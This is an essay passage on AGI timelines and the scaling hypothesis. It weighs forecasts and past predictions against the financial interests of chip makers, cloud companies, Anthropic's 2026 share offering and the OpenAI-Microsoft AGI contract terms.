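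The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

These figures are compatible with AAAI's. A researcher could believe that scaling current methods will fail and that someone will invent better ones by 2050. Someone who expects scaling to work could still give a late date because chips and power are hard to obtain. A survey of dates therefore can't show how many experts accept the scaling hypothesis.

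Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from this. The methods are not fully independent, though, because survey respondents and traders see the same new models as everyone else, and many have read the compute-based forecasts. The agreement among these methods shows that informed people have changed their minds, but it is weaker evidence for earlier dates than agreement among separate measurements would be.

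### How earlier predictions turned out

Skeptics of scaling have a mixed record. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws might not last and that they measured the wrong thing, since better prediction does not guarantee comprehension or reliability. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If the title meant that larger models would soon stop improving, it was wrong about both scale and timing.

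His complaint about reliability has held up better, because models still produce confident-sounding false statements. He also recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, and a model that checks its proofs in Lean is arguably an example.

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that the newest large models, including OpenAI's Orion, were improving less than their developers had hoped. The reports were right about Orion, which OpenAI released three months later as GPT-4.5. But reasoning models had already begun to raise scores faster, so the many readers who concluded that AI progress was slowing down were wrong. Anyone who judged progress by the size of pretraining runs would have overrated GPT-4.5 and underrated the reasoning models.

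Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning to an "age of research", now with bigger computers, after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He doubted that making everything 100 times larger would transform what AI could do, but he still expected systems that learn as well as people within 5 to 20 years.

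He predicted that progress would depend on new ideas, so continued rapid progress does not refute him. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration fits his view. But Anthropic may have needed much more research compute to find those ideas, and he never said that the research would take little compute. A transformative result from a much larger model trained with an unchanged recipe would be strong evidence against his claim.

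Forecasters without a strong view on scaling have often been too cautious. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for the following June. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
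| Best score on MMLU by June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad | 2030 (AI experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |

These misses concern timing and don't show that forecasters underestimated compute, since even a perfect forecast of training compute would have missed much of the gains on both MMLU and MATH. Chinchilla achieved the MMLU result, and most of the excess over the forecast came from its better split between parameters and text. Minerva achieved the MATH result with voting, though even without voting its score was more than double the forecast.

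People who expected faster progress have also made mistakes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented it as a plausible path, and their own median dates were somewhat later. They expected agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best models that August scored about 75%.

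In the scenario, AI assistance also speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. Greenblatt's estimate that spring implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by only about 20%. By October, METR's central figures implied that AI was adding about 80% to Anthropic's earlier rate of progress. The two measures differ, but on this comparison the acceleration came several months later than in the scenario and then grew quickly. The scenario's most dramatic predictions are for dates that have not yet arrived.

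If March 2027 passes without a superhuman programmer, the scenario will have been wrong about timing. It relies on AI systems taking over AI research, so a delay could mean that automation was harder than expected, and would be weak evidence about the value of compute. Aschenbrenner's forecast is a better test of scale because he predicted the inputs as well as the result. If effective compute reaches his target by the end of 2027 and AGI does not arrive, he overestimated the capability that much compute would produce. If compute also falls short, his forecast may only have been too early.

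## Who gains from the belief in scale

Forecasts that extrapolate compute assume that someone will keep paying for it. Anthropic alone has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is 13 times its current annualized revenue. Companies that sell computing power, or own shares in companies that buy it, gain when others believe that more of it leads to AGI. Some of them also run the experiments behind that belief and decide how much of the results outsiders can see.

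### Chip makers

Nvidia sells most of the chips that train frontier models. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $216 billion in the year to January 2026, and its gross margin is roughly 70%.

In a January 2025 speech, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described three scaling laws, for pretraining, post-training and inference. That is a fair account of how developers use compute, but it also favors Nvidia's business, since a laboratory that gives up on larger pretraining runs and lets its models reason for longer still needs chips. Nvidia gains as long as some kind of scaling continues, even if AGI never arrives or is impossible.

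Chip makers also finance their customers. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft privately bought another $26 billion of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six companies make chips or rent them out. A year earlier, AMD had granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and AMD's share price reached certain targets.

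Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips, and these cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of sales and still owns shares in the laboratory. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker has lost the $3 billion it spent making the chips and forgone whatever another customer would have paid for them. The sales also make demand for compute look stronger than it would if the laboratory had only outside money to spend.

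It is hard to judge how much this matters for Anthropic. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay for the next year's computing without the $26 billion. But some of that cash came from earlier investments by Amazon, Google and other suppliers.

### Cloud companies

Alphabet's capital spending, most of which now goes to servers and data centers, rose from $32 billion in 2023 to $91 billion in 2025, and the company expected to roughly double it in 2026. Google and Meta are looking for new funding for data centers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

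Alphabet and Amazon rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and own part of the company. Each stake was worth more than $100 billion at the public offering price. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft (Hindustan Times, *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund worries about such companies because, if AI earned less than expected, share prices would fall just as borrowers struggled to repay their debts and promised revenue failed to arrive.

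Two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) identifies them as probably SpaceX and Microsoft, which both also sell computing to Anthropic. SpaceX makes the rival Grok models too, but it can profit from Anthropic's demand for computing even if Claude outsells Grok.

### Anthropic's share offering

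Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees and others. Trading opened at $111.50, which put the value near $2 trillion.

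Anthropic received about $79.4 billion. Its seven founders had each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). At the final price, each founder would have received about $280 million.

Some of the figures behind these decisions are much more reliable than others. American rules require companies to include audited annual accounts in a share filing, but allow them to leave results for part of a year unaudited.

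| Figure | Amount | Audited |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia revenue, year to January 2026 | $216 billion | yes |
| Alphabet capital spending, 2025 | $91 billion | yes |
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | yes |
| Anthropic revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | no |
| Anthropic operating result, third quarter of 2026 | loss of $567 million | no |
| Anthropic purchase commitments and leases, September 2026 | $895.4 billion | no |
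| OpenAI computing commitments over eight years, as Sam Altman described them in November 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | no |

The third quarter shows why the source of a figure matters. In October, Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) repeated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The filing a week later showed an operating loss of about 3% of revenue. "Adjusted" profits leave out some costs that each company chooses for itself.

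Anthropic's headline loss, by contrast, makes its finances look worse than they were. The company lost $104 billion in nine months, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) attributes much of that to convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As investors' enthusiasm raised Anthropic's value, the value of what it owed those lenders rose too. Accountants record that increase as a loss, although Anthropic paid no cash for it.

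Anthropic's pitch to investors is only partly about scale. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This differs from the scaling hypothesis because the plan relies on models to find better methods, though Anthropic still needs a lot of compute to run the models and test those methods.

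Anthropic also presents itself as increasingly efficient. Its computing costs fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, and it credits better models for much of the saving. But Mint's figures imply that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or about 58% of sales, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the quarter's loss to computing that the company rented at short notice.

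### What the commitments cover

Anthropic owes only part of the $895.4 billion unconditionally. About $213.8 billion comes from contracts that Anthropic can end or that begin only if certain conditions hold, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), which leaves about $680 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those contracts have no fixed amount.

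Journalists using the first version of the filing gave totals as low as $417 billion, depending on which contracts they counted. Anyone who cites Anthropic's spending plans as evidence of confidence in scale should therefore say which total they mean.

The contracts also differ in length. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Its contract with Google is worth up to $114.5 billion through 2033.

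### Why a smooth curve suits a budget

Contracts like these are easier to sign when a formula predicts what the compute will achieve. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss that more scale can still remove. A manager who wants a larger training run can cite that prediction before spending anything.

A manager who wants the same money for new designs has nothing comparable to offer. If she funds ten projects and each has a one-in-ten chance of working, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. One success might be worth far more than a small fall in loss, but she cannot tell her board which project will succeed or when. If the money is wasted, she will also find it harder to defend herself than an executive who followed the curve as every competitor did.

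Predictable returns are worth paying for, so preferring to scale can be sensible. But scaling curves predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Nobody has a scaling law for what customers will pay for an AI model in 2036, and a board that sees a straight line on a chart may not ask whether it predicts revenue.

### Whether high costs keep rivals out

A laboratory with a large budget also gains if possible rivals and the investors who might back them believe that only large budgets lead to AGI. Few companies can sign a $110 billion contract. If training compute were the main requirement for a good model, that cost would protect the companies already able to pay it.

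The protection has been weak so far. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The price of processing text fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar, a financial research company. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April.

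Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel, so customers do pay extra for the strongest models. But models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter that Yeni Şafak examined. A large training run seems to give the company a short lead, and it has to pay for another to keep that lead.

Rivals can also benefit from compute they didn't pay for. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers. Based on Anthropic's sales for the first nine months, all customers who broke the terms would have paid it about $2 billion, which is small compared with the cost of building Claude.

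### How much of the valuation depends on AGI

Anthropic's offering price valued it at about 22 times its annual revenue, calculated as four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so investors were clearly paying for growth. In the prospectus, Anthropic suggests a possible market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all knowledge work in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That is about a third of the world's economic output. Anthropic could hardly cite that figure unless it expected AI to do much of what office workers do, so it is partly selling a promise close to AGI.

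The price itself does not require AGI, however. Suppose that Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors value it at 20 times annual profit. To be worth $1.5 trillion, it would need $75 billion of profit on $300 billion of revenue. That revenue is 4.4 times its third-quarter pace, but less than 1% of the $40 trillion. Investors who have to wait years for this growth would need still more growth, and analysts disagree about how likely it is. Morningstar estimated a fair price of $92 a share, while the investment firm Melius Research set a two-year target of $155. The research firm New Constructs called the offering "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility".

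A high share price is poor evidence that investors accept the scaling hypothesis, because some may expect AGI while others may expect a very profitable software company. Suppliers such as Nvidia can also make a fortune from chatbots and coding tools that never become generally intelligent.

### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into their agreements, which gave each company a direct financial interest in when it arrives. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off from its most valuable work by declaring that it had reached AGI.

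In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. This definition doesn't measure what a system can do, so a narrow but very profitable product might meet it. Competition might also drive prices so low that a system as capable as a person would not.

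The companies changed the terms in October 2025:

| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel of experts must verify it |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | exclude AGI | last until 2032 and include models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | exclude AGI | last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first |
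| Share of OpenAI's revenue that goes to Microsoft | tied to the period before AGI | continues until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over longer |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | restricted | allowed, alone or with others |

OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The new terms weakened the incentive to declare AGI early, because Microsoft would keep its access to the models either way. OpenAI would still have gained if the panel had agreed that it had reached AGI, because that would have ended the revenue share it paid Microsoft, which press reports put at 20%.

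Under one clause, if Microsoft built AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies described these thresholds as much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time. They presumably chose compute as a proxy because both sides can count it.

The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's revenue share payments now run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress. Reaching AGI could therefore no longer end them when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September.

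### Research that gets less of the money

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker dispute the assumptions that larger scale drives improvement and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They argue that demand for compute grows faster than performance, and that the focus on scale leads researchers to neglect problems in health, education and climate and gives a few companies too much control over the field.

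Their point about interesting problems is stronger than their claim about improvement, which fits released models better than it fits controlled experiments. On tables of data, such as hospital records, simple programs built from decision trees often do as well as neural networks or better. But a hospital doesn't need AGI to predict readmissions, so the example has little bearing on how to build it.

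Development of the largest AI models has become concentrated in companies, which built 96% of them in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated the computing available to them at 3 out of 5 or lower.

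The same team found that academics could train a model with 1 billion parameters on the hardware they have. Another group had trained the model on 64 chips in three days, and the team found settings that would take 18 days on four chips. At that rate, the four chips would need more than eight years to train a model like GPT-3 and more than 500 years for one like GPT-4, even if the models fitted in their memory. Outsiders who can check claims about small models therefore have to rely on what a few companies report about large ones.

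In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, François Chollet said OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that frontier laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that excitement about language models had drawn everyone away from other ideas.

Companies have clearly become less open, since they no longer disclose even how much compute they use to train their best models. It is much harder to establish whether other research has suffered. If AI funding grew from $10 billion to $100 billion while the money for alternatives to language models grew from $2 billion to $5 billion, the alternatives' share would fall from 20% to 5%, but they would have more money than before. They could still be worse off if the boom made chips and researchers so expensive that $5 billion bought less than $2 billion used to.

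Evidence for Chollet's claim would have to show what researchers would have done without the boom. One could compare research groups whose budgets were protected from changes in fashion with similar groups that had to compete for money after ChatGPT. The claim would gain support if the protected groups kept working on other approaches and made faster progress while the rest switched to language models. It would gain more if someone later reached AGI with an idea from before 2022 that researchers had dropped for lack of funds and that would have worked on the computers of the time.

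If the successful idea needs chips that exist only because of the boom, or relies on code that language models wrote, the same evidence would count against him. Results on his own tests already suggest such dependence on the boom. In June 2026, the team that went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest was leading it with a small open-source language model, so the boom had given researchers outside the big companies tools as well as competition.

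A lack of compute could push academics toward new ideas, because they cannot compete on scale. But this would help them little if nobody accepts those ideas without large experiments.

### Incentives on the other side

Companies that sell AI also have a strong reason to want smaller models, because a smaller model that does the same work saves money on every answer. In the third quarter, a 10% cut in computing costs would have saved Anthropic nearly $1 billion and turned its loss into a profit of about $400 million. Price competition adds to the pressure to cut costs. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and customers have begun to limit how much their engineers spend on AI.

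The critics of scaling have interests too, since several of them lead companies that depend on a different approach:

| Critic | Company | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | about $3 billion |
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | about $1 billion |
| Sara Hooker | Adaption Labs | $50 million |

People who doubt scaling can also have a stake in the debate. Chollet co-founded Ndea, a company that pursues other methods, and an investor who thinks larger language models will soon reach AGI has little reason to back it. He also runs the tests that language models once failed. Luccioni worked at Hugging Face, which hosts many small open models, when she wrote against the bigger-is-better paradigm. University researchers who doubt scaling may want grants for the work they can afford to do.

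The three companies in the table have raised about $4 billion, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic's offering raised in a day. But a founder whose company depends on scaling being insufficient may have more at stake personally than a chip maker that sells to everyone. Nvidia has invested in both Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, so it stands to gain even if the critics are right.

### What an interest can show

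None of these interests is evidence about whether scaling works. A drug company profits if its drug is effective, and many of its drugs are. Its financial interest is a reason for someone else to examine the trial, but whether to believe the result depends on the quality of the trial.

The original scaling laws have held up under checks by other researchers. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped publish them in 2020. They had much less to gain at the time, though they worked at OpenAI, which had recently received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. DeepMind later corrected their advice on model size, and outside researchers corrected DeepMind's constants, but neither correction overturned the basic finding.

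People also publish results that go against their employers' interests. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the company's own largest model, Gopher, was too big. Genewein and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers, yet they report broad agreement that the current approach is not enough for AGI.

Self-interest does more damage when a company controls the evidence. OpenAI left the compute figures off its first reasoning charts and did not disclose its failures on mathematical problems, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. Each company may have had a good commercial reason, but a favorable claim deserves less weight when the evidence that could contradict it is secret. The same applies when critics describe the promise of an alternative they have not released.

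### Whether the money follows results

Large budgets would be modest evidence for the value of scale if companies spent in response to the results of earlier spending. But if they spend because investors, suppliers and rivals all expect them to, the budgets give no further reason to believe in scale.

Anthropic's recent growth seems to owe more to results than to belief in scale. Its quarterly revenue grew 30-fold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the share of revenue spent on computing fell. Customers with no stake in the company presumably paid because they found the models useful.

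Anthropic's commitments depend much more on expected demand. Payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion total falls due by the end of 2030, or about $100 billion a year. To keep computing at 48% of sales, Anthropic would need to average more than $200 billion a year in revenue over that period, three times its current rate. Demand to date cannot justify the whole sum, though any company that builds ahead of demand takes a similar risk.

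Knowing how Anthropic divides its computing would help show whether its spending follows results or a belief in scale. The computing that serves paying customers follows results almost by definition, but it isn't evidence of whether a larger model would be closer to AGI. Training runs and experiments are based on a belief about what they will achieve. If their share of the total rose while customers' use stayed flat, that would suggest the belief in scale was driving the spending.

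Another sign is what people do after a disappointment. When GPT-4.5 fell short, OpenAI changed how it used compute, moving its effort to post-training, but did not conclude that it should buy less. Investors also lowered their expectations for Anthropic's value, from $2 trillion in mid-August to $1.5 trillion in late October, as its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to about 45%. Then the shares opened 34% above the offering price on the first day of trading, with no new results to explain the rise.

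*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor who expects Anthropic to do well, thinks the market is moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" and will judge companies by outcomes. Anthropic's decision about its SpaceX contract could soon show whether it judges its own spending the same way. The contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, and from early 2027 Anthropic can leave it with 90 days' notice. If customers are using the capacity, keeping the contract will make sense regardless of beliefs about AGI. If sales growth has stalled and Anthropic keeps paying in order to train larger models, it will be betting on scale before the evidence supports it.
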